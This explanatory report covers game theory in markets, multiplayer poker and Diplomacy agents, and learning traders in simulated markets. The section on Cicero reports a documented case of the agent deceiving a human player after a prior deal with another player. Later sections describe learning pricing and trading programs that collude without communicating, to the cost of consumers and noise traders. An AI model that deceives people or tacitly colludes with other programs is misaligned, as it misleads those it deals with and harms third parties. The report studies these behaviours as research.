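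Sharing is hard to sustain, though. Suppose the asset is worth $1 more than expected. A single trader would buy 1,000 shares, so two who share buy 500 each, and the price rises by 50 cents on average. If one of them breaks ranks while the market makers' pricing rule stays the same, the best order is 750 shares. The price now rises by 62.5 cents, leaving a margin of 37.5 cents. The one who broke ranks earns about $281, and the other earns about $188. (These are also the averages over all values of $d$, because profit is proportional to $d^2$, which averages 1.)

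The partner would have trouble noticing the extra 250 shares, because noise orders routinely move the total by 1,000. Kyle did not let the informed trader commit to a strategy in advance, arguing that trading is anonymous and informed traders have strong incentives to cheat.

The pricing rule would soon change too. The two informed traders now earn $469 between them while noise traders still lose $500, so market makers make an average profit of $31. Competition among market makers would remove that profit by reducing the price impact. Once everyone has adjusted, the two traders earn $236 each. Simulations with learning traders test whether programs end up earning that amount or closer to $250 each.

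Kyle's straight-line pricing rule is a simplification. *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) explains that real price impact is generally not proportional to order size and fades over time. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, measured impact for every liquid stock on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over nearly eight years. It grew roughly with the square root of order size, so an order four times as large moved the price about twice as far. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) found the same pattern for Apple shares, using only the anonymous public record of orders. A square-root rule would change the dollar amounts in the example, but the conflict remains as long as one trader's buying raises the price that the others pay.

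### Zero-sum as a whole, but not between the traders

Kyle's model is zero-sum across the whole market, but two informed traders in it play a general-sum game with each other. When they compete, they gain a combined $471 on average, noise traders lose $471 and market makers break even. When they cooperate, the noise traders' loss rises to $500.

*The One-Period Kyle Model Has One Equilibrium* (Monteiro and Tourky, 2026) proves that noise traders can lose at most $500 on average if market makers price correctly, whatever rule turns the asset's value into informed orders. Two traders who share the single-trader strategy therefore get the best possible joint result.

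Noise traders have much the same role here as the dummy player who absorbed the two drivers' losses at the bridge. *On zero-sum game formulation of non zero-sum game* (2018) describes a similar construction for any number of players, so knowing that a many-player market is zero-sum doesn't help much in deciding how to trade in it.

Long-running games that pass from one state to another, as a market does from day to day, can be even harder to solve. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) shows that just finding an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium can be PPAD-hard in such games with three players, if each player's strategy can depend only on the current state.

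The minimax strategy that protects a chess player earns a trader nothing. If the other informed traders want only to do harm and can trade without limit, they can push the price above the asset's value whenever the trader buys and below it whenever the trader sells. The only way to guarantee against a loss is then to place no orders. To earn anything, a trader has to rely on the fact that real competitors want to make money.

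Informed traders can even earn more when they all know less. Dridi and Germain also solved the model for traders who each receive an imperfect signal of the asset's value. Suppose five traders' signals contain independent errors with the same standard deviation as the value itself. Their formula gives each trader about $79, compared with $75 when all five know the value exactly. Worse information makes them trade less aggressively, which has part of the effect of an agreement to trade less. In a two-player zero-sum game, by contrast, no change can make both players better off.

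Unlike the lemonade sellers, who had infinitely many equilibria to choose from, traders in these models know which equilibrium to expect. Their difficulty is that they would all prefer an outcome that is not an equilibrium. Kyle showed that the one-trader model has only one equilibrium with straight-line rules, and Monteiro and Tourky later proved that it has no other equilibria. Dridi and Germain proved uniqueness with several traders, provided the price is a straight-line function of total orders.

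### Markets and board games compared

Kyle's model is much closer to a board game than a real market is, because everyone in it knows the rules, the number of players and the odds.

| Feature | Chess or tournament poker | Financial market |
|---|---|---|
| Players | A few, known to one another | Hundreds or more, who come and go |
| Rules | Complete and public | Public for orders, but payoffs depend on unknown values |
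| Simulator | Follows directly from the rules | Has to include a guess about how others react |
| Opponents | May adapt, but play the same game | Change their methods, goals and size |
| Success | Wins or chips | Profit, in which luck is hard to separate from skill |
| Communication | Little or none allowed | Possible, including indirectly through prices |
| Law | House rules | Financial regulation and competition law |

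The number of players is the most visible difference. Sato and Kanazawa counted 878 active traders in Tokyo between September 2015 and November 2019. They defined a trader as active if it placed at least 10,000 orders, counting a run of purchases or a run of sales as one order. A trading program can't model each of them the way a poker program models five opponents, and it may not know which of them are present.

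The lack of a faithful simulator is probably a bigger obstacle for methods like the one behind Pluribus. Pluribus could replay a hand with a different action, but past prices don't show what would have happened if someone had placed a larger order. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, describe the trading environment as complex and difficult to model accurately, and warn that methods that rely on a model may use a wrong one. Even the mechanical rules vary. A stop order turns into a market order once the price reaches a chosen level, but according to the SEC guide, trading venues differ over what triggers it.

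Learning in the live market instead is expensive. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, slides commenting on the paper of the same name, Yang doubted that traders would have enough observations to train an algorithm properly, since market conditions probably vary widely from one episode to the next. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Aldridge, An and colleagues (2026) point out that adaptive algorithms keep changing the market itself, which complicates testing. A program that passes every test on last year's market may face different competitors this year.

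Profit from a single round is a weak measure of a trader's success because it varies so much. Two traders who share the single-trader strategy earn $250 each on average, with a standard deviation of about $433 per round. Distinguishing that average from the competitive average of $236 with reasonable confidence would take roughly 3,700 rounds. At one round per trading day, that is about 15 years, and the market would have to stay the same throughout.

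Even over the long run, above-average profit doesn't prove that traders are colluding, and colluding traders don't always earn it. *Competition and collusion among strategic traders who face uncertainty* (Banerjee and Malikov, 2025) studies two informed traders who don't know whether noise trading is heavy or light, while the market maker does. Colluding traders respond to this uncertainty by cutting back sharply, and more than competing traders do, because each considers how heavy trading harms the other. Applied to the example here, with traders who know the asset's value exactly, the paper's formulas give competitors a higher joint profit than colluders once the standard deviation of noise orders is equally likely to be about 570 or 1,300 shares.

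The house can remove poker players who discuss their hands. In a market, traders learn something about one another from every price, and no rule could prevent that. According to Dou and colleagues, competition law has traditionally looked for a formal agreement or communication. Two programs that each learned separately to hold back might never agree or communicate, yet noise traders would lose the same $500 to them as to an explicit cartel.

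### The trader too small to move the price

The strongest objection to treating trading as a multi-agent problem is that most traders, unlike Kyle's informed trader, trade too little to move the price much. In the worked example, someone who buys 10 shares moves the price by half a cent. If the asset is worth $1 more than expected, this reduces the buyer's profit from $10 to $9.95. Kyle quotes the economist Fischer Black's description of a liquid market as one where investors can always trade small amounts very close to the current price.

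Such a trader can treat the market as a fixed environment, because other people's decisions determine the price but don't respond to the trader's orders. The task is then forecasting, which suits single-agent methods, meaning those that train one decision-maker without modelling anyone else's strategy. Economists often make the same simplification. Goldstein's slides describe a well-known model by Grossman and Stiglitz in which traders learn from the price but ignore their own effect on it.

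A small trader also avoids much of the simulator problem. An extra 10 shares would have barely changed past prices, so testing a strategy on historical data gives a reasonable estimate of what it would have earned. The guarantees that disappear with a third player matter very little to this trader. The market may still change after the test, as any environment can, so the trader still has a forecasting problem.

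The objection fails for large orders. By Sato and Kanazawa's average figures, buying 10% of a stock's daily trading volume moves its price by about 27% of a typical day's movement. They measured the combined effect of whole runs of orders, so the figure already accounts for buyers who split an order into pieces. A large trader could still use a single-agent method by including an estimated price impact as a cost. That works until others change their behaviour in response, as the market makers do in Kyle's model when informed traders buy more.

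### Crowded strategies and copied models

A small trader can also be part of a large group making the same trade. A strategy is crowded when many traders follow it at once, often because they are acting on similar information. Stein (2009) pointed out in an address, *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency*, that traders can't know in real time how many others are using the same model. Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang (2025) retell one of Stein's examples in *Trading in Crowded Markets*. When the index provider MSCI was about to change the weights of stocks in its indices in 2001 and 2002, traders bought the stocks that index funds would soon have to buy. So many did this that prices overshot and the expected gains didn't appear.

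Kyle and colleagues built a model of this mistake. Each trader receives a private signal and holds a belief, possibly wrong, about what share of the other traders have equally good information. Traders who underestimate that share take larger positions and trade more aggressively. They earn less than they expect because the price already reflects more of their information than they realize. Traders who overestimate the share take smaller positions, trade less aggressively, and may earn more than they expect.

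In the model, crowded markets are also prone to abrupt crashes, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns* (Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke, 2020) examines momentum trading, which means buying assets that have recently risen and selling those that have fallen. In its model, crowding creates a risk of extreme losses if traders ignore the feedback between their orders, but not if they account for it. In its data on institutional holdings, more crowding was generally linked to a lower expected risk of a crash. In both papers, the outcome depends on what traders believe about one another. A program trained on past prices as though its orders had no effect ignores this feedback.

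Copies of the same model can crowd into a trade without anyone having to reach the same idea independently. Suppose 100 customers run the same program and each copy buys 10 shares. Each order alone moves the price by half a cent, but under the single-trader pricing rule, together they move it by 50 cents. That removes half the profit on a $1 mispricing, and 200 copies would remove all of it. Each copy's historical test was accurate only for one small trader acting alone.

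Dou and colleagues note that AI trading systems often rely on similar underlying models, and compare this to competing retailers that buy pricing software from the same supplier. Aldridge and colleagues warn that connected systems at different institutions may behave alike and make the market less stable. Measuring how often this happens would require data on real crashes and pricing. A developer can't rule it out by checking the size of one customer's orders, because the effect depends on the combined orders of all copies of the system.

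### Auctions and road traffic

Many auctions are closer to board games than the stock market is. They have written rules, a definite end and sometimes a short list of bidders, which makes a useful simulator easier to build. They also share the central feature of Kyle's model, because bidders compete with one another but all benefit from low prices, and any restraint they show lowers the seller's revenue. The small-trader objection is weaker in an auction for a single item, where one extra bid can decide the price, but stronger for a minor advertiser in a huge online auction.

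A crash hurts everyone involved and a smooth merge helps everyone, so road traffic has no equivalent of the noise trader, whose losses pay for everyone else's gains. Drivers can ignore each other's strategies in some decisions but not in others. One car's choice of route hardly changes the congestion, so a driver choosing a route resembles the small trader, at least until a navigation app sends thousands of cars down the same side street. Merging involves only a few drivers, who react to each other within seconds, so each driver's actions affect the others.

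## Matches against people in multiplayer poker and Diplomacy

Pluribus could beat professionals at poker without having learned to cooperate, because a poker player needs nothing from the others at the table. In Diplomacy, every player needs allies, and a program that had learned only from self-play did badly among people. Driving also requires cooperation, since a driver who wants to merge needs somebody to make room.

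### How Pluribus plays

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear in stages over four rounds of betting. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise. Two players make forced bets at the start of each hand, and players measure their winnings in units of the larger one, called the big blind. According to Facebook AI, the big blind in the Pluribus matches was 100 chips, and everyone started each hand with 10,000.

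The no-limit version allows any whole-number bet from 100 chips up to the player's entire stack, which creates far too many situations to consider one by one. Brown and Sandholm simplified the game by abstraction, treating similar situations as identical. Pluribus considers between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision, since betting $201 is hardly different from betting $200. It also groups similar hands, such as a ten-high straight and a nine-high straight. This grouping loses details that matter against experts, so during a match the program applies it only to betting rounds after the current one.

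Self-play on the reduced game produced the blueprint, a complete but coarse strategy for all six seats. The computation took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first betting round. After that, or earlier if an opponent bets an unusual amount, it searches for a better strategy for the hand in progress. Each search takes between 1 and 33 seconds.

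A chess program looks some moves ahead and gives each position it reaches a fixed value. Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails when information is hidden. Suppose Player 1 chooses first, in secret, and expects Player 2 to pick each action a third of the time. Looking one move ahead, Player 1 finds that rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero, so always playing rock seems as good as anything else. A real opponent would notice and switch to paper. The value of the position after Player 1's move depends on Player 1's whole strategy, so no fixed number can represent it.

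Where Pluribus's search stops before the end of a hand, it lets each remaining player, including Pluribus, choose among four ways of playing the rest. One is the blueprint, and the other three are versions of it, each leaning towards folding, calling or raising. With three players left, that makes 64 combinations. A lopsided plan scores badly because an opponent can choose the continuation that exploits it.

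The program also has to avoid giving away its cards. If a player bets only with the best possible hand, everyone else learns to fold. So before acting, Pluribus works out what it would do with every pair of cards it could be holding, balances its bets across them all, and plays the action for the pair it actually has.

### The matches against professionals

In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The professionals played under aliases that stayed the same throughout, so they could study each opponent's habits. They shared $50,000 according to their results.

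In the other format, one professional played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. The *Science* paper reports that Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson together lost an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15 thousandths. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the world's best at this form of poker, played after the final version of the paper was submitted, and his result is in Facebook AI's announcement.

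| Human players | Hands | Pluribus's margin (thousandths of a big blind per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five professionals at a time | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Darren Elias, against five copies | 5,000 | 40 | 22 |
| Chris Ferguson, against five copies | 5,000 | 25 | 20 |
| Linus Loeliger, against five copies | 5,000 | 5 | 10 |

A margin of 48 means winning about $4.80 per hand when the big blind is $100. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high rate against elite players. The margins for the two formats aren't directly comparable, because in the first, one copy of the program won money from five people, while in the second, five copies shared one person's losses.

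All these figures are corrected for luck, because top professionals commonly lose money over 10,000 hands just from bad cards. The researchers used a method called AIVAT, which estimates how favourable each situation was and subtracts that from the winnings. If the program is dealt a very strong hand, for example, part of what it wins doesn't count. Facebook AI says this gave significant results with about a tenth of the hands normally needed.

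Even so, the main result is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about −1 to 97, so the true margin could be anywhere from nothing to twice the estimate. Brown and Sandholm used a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was profitable. The p-value was 0.028, meaning that a program with no advantage would do at least this well about 3 times in 100. A two-sided test at the usual 5% level would have narrowly missed significance.

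The other format makes luck a less likely explanation. With Loeliger included, the three professionals lost an average of 23 thousandths of a big blind per hand, a little more than twice the standard error. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that Pluribus was better than these professionals as a group, but they don't show that it was better than each one. Loeliger's loss is too small to distinguish from breaking even, and the researchers couldn't reliably measure any individual's win rate in the main experiment.

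### Why a fixed strategy was enough

Pluribus never adjusted to its opponents. The professionals could have taken advantage of this by going easy on one another and hard on the program, like the two matching players in the odd-one-out game. But they didn't know who else was playing, and each earned money for their own results. In the other format, the five copies of Pluribus couldn't have deliberately coordinated, because they had no information about who their opponents were.

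Pluribus didn't need partners either. It could win a pot whether or not the other players liked it, trusted it or understood its strategy. It even used "donk betting", which means opening a round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call, far more often than professionals, who usually avoid it.

A fixed strategy wins less money from weak players than one that adapts to them. Brown explained in a 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that a strong human can get a good sense of an opponent within a dozen hands, while the poker programs of the mid-2010s needed about 10,000. An expert human might therefore win more from a bad player than those programs would. Professionals have fewer weaknesses to exploit, so adapting to them would probably have gained Pluribus less.

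### Diplomacy and the need for allies

Diplomacy is set on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. Each of the seven players starts with three or four military units. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them at the same time. A unit can move, hold or support another unit, including another player's. Support works only if it matches the other unit's order exactly, so two players who both want to attack a third can still fail by choosing different targets.

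If the game ends in a draw, tournaments often score it by squaring each player's number of centres and dividing by the sum of all the squares. Players with 16, 10, 5 and 3 centres would get about 66%, 26%, 6% and 2%. The scores always add to 100%, so the game as a whole is zero-sum, but two neighbours who stop fighting each other can both gain at the expense of a third. Informed traders in Kyle's model can also gain at a third party's expense by competing less with each other.

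Most of the early research used "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players can communicate only through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced DORA, an agent that learned the game entirely through self-play. One neural network generates possible orders for each player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. On each turn, regret matching finds an approximate equilibrium among these orders, and training then moves both networks' outputs closer to the result.

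The number of possible orders is itself a problem because a player often has more than $10^{20}$ combinations in one turn. In one position that Bakhtin and colleagues describe, only two of Austria's possible combinations would dislodge a French unit, and picking orders at random would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA looks for such combinations by starting with ones that already seem good and changing the orders of a few neighbouring units.

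The team first tested DORA in a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, with the same map and the same vast choice of orders. Top players of this version could practise against DORA without limit before the official games. DORA averaged 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck, so self-play had worked despite the size of the game.

### DORA among six strangers

In the seven-player game, the team put one copy of an agent among six copies of another. An agent as good as its opponents should score one seventh, or about 14.3%. The team mainly compared its agent with SearchBot, an earlier agent that had learned from human games.

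| Lone agent | Six opponents | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---:|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first training run | DORA, second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second training run | DORA, first training run | 3.2% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| SearchBot | Self-play agent that started from human games | 0.5% |

A lone SearchBot barely scores against six copies of DORA, so DORA isn't simply a weak player. It plays well with copies of itself but poorly with agents that play like people.

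The clearest evidence comes from the two training runs of DORA, which used the same method and differed only in the random numbers they started from. The agent from each run did badly among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that the runs had probably settled on different equilibria, like the lemonade sellers whose individually sound solutions don't fit together.

Six identical copies also have an advantage over any outsider because they all play the same way. That can't be the whole explanation, since the self-play agent that started from human games scored 36.3% alone against six SearchBots. A lone agent can do very well if it can roughly predict how the others will behave.

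### Staying close to human play

Starting from human games isn't enough on its own, because further self-play gradually moves an agent away from human habits. A method called piKL, which Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps pulling it back. It begins with an anchor policy, written $\tau$, which a network learns by imitating human players. The agent then looks for a strategy $\pi$ that makes the following as large as possible:

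$$u(\pi)-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

Here $u(\pi)$ is the agent's expected score given how the others play. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the strategy departs from human play and is zero if the two are identical. The number $\lambda$ sets the price of departing. After enough rounds of planning, the probability of an action $a$ is roughly proportional to

$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

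where $Q(a)$ is the average score the action would bring.

Suppose people support an attack on the left 90% of the time and one on the right 10% of the time. If the two are equally good, the agent also chooses left 90% of the time, whatever the value of $\lambda$. If attacking on the right would instead raise its score by 5 percentage points, the agent chooses right about 15% of the time with $\lambda=0.1$ and about 94% of the time with $\lambda=0.01$. The agent therefore follows human habits when choosing between equally good conventions, but it can still avoid a human mistake that would lower its score enough.

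Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used a range of values for $\lambda$ instead of one. During planning, their agent, Diplodocus, treats the other players as a mixture of people who stick closely to habit and people who mostly play to win. It uses a very low $\lambda$ when choosing its own orders. Diplodocus therefore expects human-like behaviour from others and looks for the strongest reply to it.

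Diplodocus played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one AI agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus took part, along with DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to do as well as possible against an imitation of human players. Each agent played 50 games.

| Player | Games | Average score | Standard error | Rank |
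|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked human | 13 | 25% | 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | 3 | 32 |

The ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games. They are based on Elo ratings, which adjust for opponents' strength and for the country each player was assigned.

DORA, whose two-player version had beaten top humans, was below average here. It scored 14 points lower than Diplodocus-High, a gap nearly three times its standard error, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The gaps at the top are much less certain, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament doesn't prove Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. Games among AI agents gave stronger evidence that it is better than BRBot. The two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and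 28% in those games and BRBot scored 18%, each with a standard error of about one point.

Three expert players also judged the agents' moves without knowing which agent had made them. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three said they would most like to cooperate with a version of it.

Although Diplodocus stayed close to human play, it repeatedly found strategies that experienced players would usually avoid. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects experts' accounts of such systems, describes a game in which Diplodocus moved early into one of Austria's home centres. Players would often take this as an act of war, but the account links the move to the way Diplodocus formed alliances.

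### Cicero and the argument about honesty

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn and can promise anything. Cicero, which Meta presented in November 2022, negotiates in English. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a language model with 2.7 billion parameters combined with planning algorithms. The planner, which uses a form of piKL, chooses Cicero's planned orders and the orders it will try to get the other player to give. The language model then writes messages to fit that plan.

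Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The comparison with opponents slightly overstates the result, because every point Cicero took left less for the other six players. Its score was about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

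Cicero's developers described it as largely honest and helpful towards the people it spoke to. Peter Park and colleagues disputed this in a 2024 survey of deception by AI systems. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then told England it would help defend against anyone who invaded there, and reported back to Germany once England believed this promise.

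Part of the disagreement is about what honesty requires. Cicero's design ties each message to its plan at the time, but doesn't make Cicero keep a promise after the plan changes. A player who says "I'll support you" and later finds a better move has broken a promise without necessarily lying. The North Sea example is harder to excuse this way, because the agreement with Germany came before the promise. A few conversations don't show how often this happened, but they show that the design didn't prevent it.

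Deception may have contributed little to Cicero's success. Duffy and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, which found that Cicero won mainly through better strategy and much less through better communication. Brown told Latent Space that many AI safety researchers had liked Cicero's design because its messages follow from specific planned moves, which makes its behaviour easier to steer and interpret. That is an advantage, but somebody still has to check that the plans are acceptable.

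### Hanabi, where everyone wins or loses together

The same problem with conventions appears even when players have no conflicting goals. In the card game Hanabi, players share a single score and can see everyone's cards except their own. They can give only a limited number of hints, so a hint such as "this card is blue" often has to mean something more, perhaps "play it now" or "don't throw it away". During self-play, copies of a program can develop a private code that a human partner has no way of knowing.

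Bakhtin and colleagues cite two studies of Hanabi as evidence that simple forms of self-play do poorly with people or human-like partners. One of them, by Ho Chit Siu and colleagues in 2021, found more mixed results. Teams of one person and one program scored about the same whether the program was learned or followed hand-written rules, but people clearly preferred the rule-based partner and generally disliked the learned one. The learned partner was trained with a method designed to avoid private codes, so this dislike may extend even to programs that go beyond ordinary self-play.

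### Brown's view in 2025

Brown told Latent Space that the team first tried the approach to Diplomacy that had worked in poker, which was to compute an equilibrium and play it. It didn't work because Diplomacy players have to adapt to the people around them. Brown compared playing without adapting to speaking English at a table where everyone else is speaking French.

In the same interview, Brown said that outside two-player zero-sum games, the defensive minimax strategy is "not a useful policy anymore". Self-play there becomes "much more difficult" because it is no longer obvious what the system should try to achieve. He gave an example from mathematics, where one model sets problems and another tries to solve them. The first can win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which is hard but teaches nothing interesting.

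Self-play can work with more than two players. Pluribus learned through it, and so did Diplodocus, with human games as an anchor. Bakhtin and colleagues distinguish games by whether they involve cooperation, and describe six-player poker as a highly adversarial game in which self-play still succeeds. This distinction fits the results better than a rule based on the number of players. Knowing that a market is multiplayer is therefore little help in predicting whether self-play will work there, because that depends on how much traders need one another to behave predictably.

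### Language models at the table

General-purpose language models can now play these games from a written description, without special training. Most published contests are between models, so they show which model is stronger but not how well any of them would play against a professional.

The largest is Game Arena, run by Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, Kelly (2026) explains that Google DeepMind added poker and the party game Werewolf because people rarely have complete information when they make decisions. However, the poker is for two players, so its results are not direct evidence about multiplayer poker.

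*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports poker results for ten models available in February 2026. Each model played about 180,000 hands, and every deal was played twice, with the models swapping cards the second time. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands. Pluribus won 4.8 per 100 in its main match, but the difference is mostly due to GPT-5.2 facing weaker opponents. One of them, GPT-5 mini, lost 94.9 per 100, more than the 75 it would have lost by folding every hand.

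The multiplayer test is Werewolf, in which two of the eight players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings after about 31,500 games, but Gemini 3 Pro had lost money at poker. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that strength in one game doesn't consistently carry over to another, even when both seem to test strategy.

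Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues' *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* provides some evidence from larger poker tables. Language models write poker programs, which then compete in a six-player tournament. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best, and the leading models generally produced balanced or aggressive players. The benchmark tests how well a model designs a strategy in advance, which is closer to how people built Pluribus than to playing each hand by conversation.

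In another contest, PokerBattle, nine models played one another for several days. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that OpenAI's o3 finished $36,691 ahead. Each model played only about 3,800 hands, according to Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues. Good professionals can lose money over 10,000 hands through bad luck alone, so the final order is weak evidence of the models' relative skill.

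An overall winner can also be weaker than other models at some skills. *Poker Arena* (2026) ran 50 tournaments with seven leading models and scored them on nine abilities, such as choosing the size of a bet. Four models each led on at least one ability. Giving the models a lasting memory helped GPT, made Kimi worse and left Claude about the same. The study had no human players for comparison.

Duffy and colleagues had each model play France in 20 games of Diplomacy with negotiation, against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 did best. The models were far from mastering the game, since between 6% and 14% of their orders were invalid. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since.

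Of the two leaders, o3 was clearly ahead of Kimi-K2 without negotiation, but with negotiation its lead could easily have been chance. Other players stayed friendly to o3 even as it grew powerful, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that it then became reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, a model that is good at making friends could score worse for that reason.

More aggressive instructions also raised Devstral-Small's record as France from 3 wins in 10 games to 9 in 10. A leaderboard therefore measures a model together with its instructions, and a company that writes different instructions may get a different ranking.

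### What a win establishes

A win over people shows only that a system was stronger than those people, under those rules, during the match. DORA's two-player results show this limit most clearly. After DORA had beaten top human players, Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. That program won 90.5% of its games against DORA, or 85.8% when DORA used extra search during play. None of the human players had exploited these weaknesses well enough to win the match, despite unlimited practice.

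Bakhtin and colleagues point out that exploiting a fixed opponent is much easier than playing well against everyone, so the result doesn't show that DORA is a bad player. But it does weaken the argument that Pluribus must be hard to exploit because professionals failed to exploit it, since a program trained to do so might have succeeded. People can also learn to beat a program as they gain experience, which Brown and Sandholm note happened after AI systems beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

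Small changes in the rules can matter as much as a change of opponent. A hold'em player has two private cards, which can be any of 1,326 pairs. A player in Omaha, a related game, has four, which allows 270,725 combinations. Brown told Latent Space that the approach used for hold'em breaks down as the number of hidden possibilities grows, and that Omaha is still difficult even with shortcuts. If an approach needs substantial work to move from one card game to a similar one, its success in card games is weak evidence that it would work in a market.

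How organizers pay players also affects what a match measures. The poker professionals earned more by playing better. The Diplomacy players received an hourly wage, because rewarding results could have encouraged them to collude. That was sensible for a fair test, but real competitors often have an incentive to collude, and the tournament can't show how Diplodocus would have performed against a group secretly working against it.

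Luck is also easier to correct for in poker than in trading. AIVAT can remove much of the luck from match results because the rules specify the odds of every card and the researchers know exactly how their own program would have played each hand. A trading firm can't correct its profits in the same way because nobody has a faithful simulator of a market.

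## Experiments with learning traders in simulated markets

Economists have no faithful simulator of a real market either, but they can build a simplified one, fill it with learning programs and record what the programs do. In Kyle's model, two informed traders earn $236 each if they compete and $250 each if they both hold back. Experiments can test whether traders that learn by trial and error end up with one of these profits or something in between.

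Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, gives two reasons for experimenting with learning traders in simulated markets. Theory can't yet describe how large learning algorithms behave when they interact, and no available data show which traders use which algorithm.

### How Q-learning works

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. Q-learning, one of its simplest forms, keeps a table with a row for each state (a situation the program can recognize) and a column for each action. Each cell holds a Q-value, which estimates how much reward the program will get from then on if it takes that action in that state and then acts as well as it can.

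Every round follows the same steps:

1. The program finds the row for its current state.
2. It usually takes the action with the highest number in that row, which is exploitation. Sometimes it picks an action at random, which is exploration. Random picks become rarer as training goes on.
3. It receives a payoff and sees the next state.
4. It updates a single cell, the one for the state it was in and the action it took.

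The update rule is

$$Q(s,x)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,x)+\alpha\left[\pi+\rho\max_{x'}Q(s',x')\right]$$

where $s$ is the old state, $x$ the action, $\pi$ the payoff and $s'$ the new state. The bracket adds the payoff to the best number in the new state's row, which $\rho$ shrinks a little because that money comes later. The forgetting rate $\alpha$ sets how far the cell moves towards the new figure.

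Suppose the cell and the best cell in the next row both hold 1,000, with $\rho=0.95$ and $\alpha=0.01$. A payoff of 50 makes the bracket 50 + 950 = 1,000, so the cell stays at 1,000. A loss of 150 makes the bracket −150 + 950 = 800, and the cell drops to 998. A single loss like this has little effect, but a run of them can push the cell's value below those of its neighbours.

Pluribus could estimate the results of actions it didn't take, but a Q-learner gets feedback only on the action it took. If the Q-learner underestimates the value of a good action, it can correct the error only by trying that action again.

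### From shop prices to trading orders

*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Emilio Calvano and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices for a few competing firms over many rounds. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level and to maintain them by punishing any firm that cut its price.

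The Q-learners learned slowly. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), a Q-learner has to estimate the value of every price after every combination of recent prices. It also can't learn to collude while its rivals are still choosing prices at random, because a random rival never punishes anyone, so collusion can appear only after most of the exploration is over.

It was far from obvious that the result of these experiments would hold in a financial market. The firms in them can see one another's prices, whereas traders can't see one another's orders, and noise traders make the market price less informative.

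### The simulated market

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders in an extended version of Kyle's model with Q-learners, usually two of them. Each round, a new asset trades once and then pays out. The learners know exactly what it is worth, while noise traders place random orders as before.

The extension adds information-insensitive investors, who buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above, regardless of why the price moved. They might be pension funds hedging a risk, or private investors who trade on chart patterns. The market maker now aims both to avoid being left with a large holding and to keep the price close to the asset's true value. It works out its pricing rule from the last 10,000 rounds.

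Each learner's input consists only of the asset's current value, the previous asset's value and the previous price. It doesn't include any trader's orders or the number of rivals. With 10 possible values for each asset and 31 price levels, the learner's table has 3,100 rows. Each row has a cell for each of 15 order sizes, for a total of 46,500 cells.

The added investors change the market more than they may seem to. In the formula for the price, the market maker's best estimate of the asset's value has a weight of

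$$\frac{\theta}{\xi^2+\theta}$$

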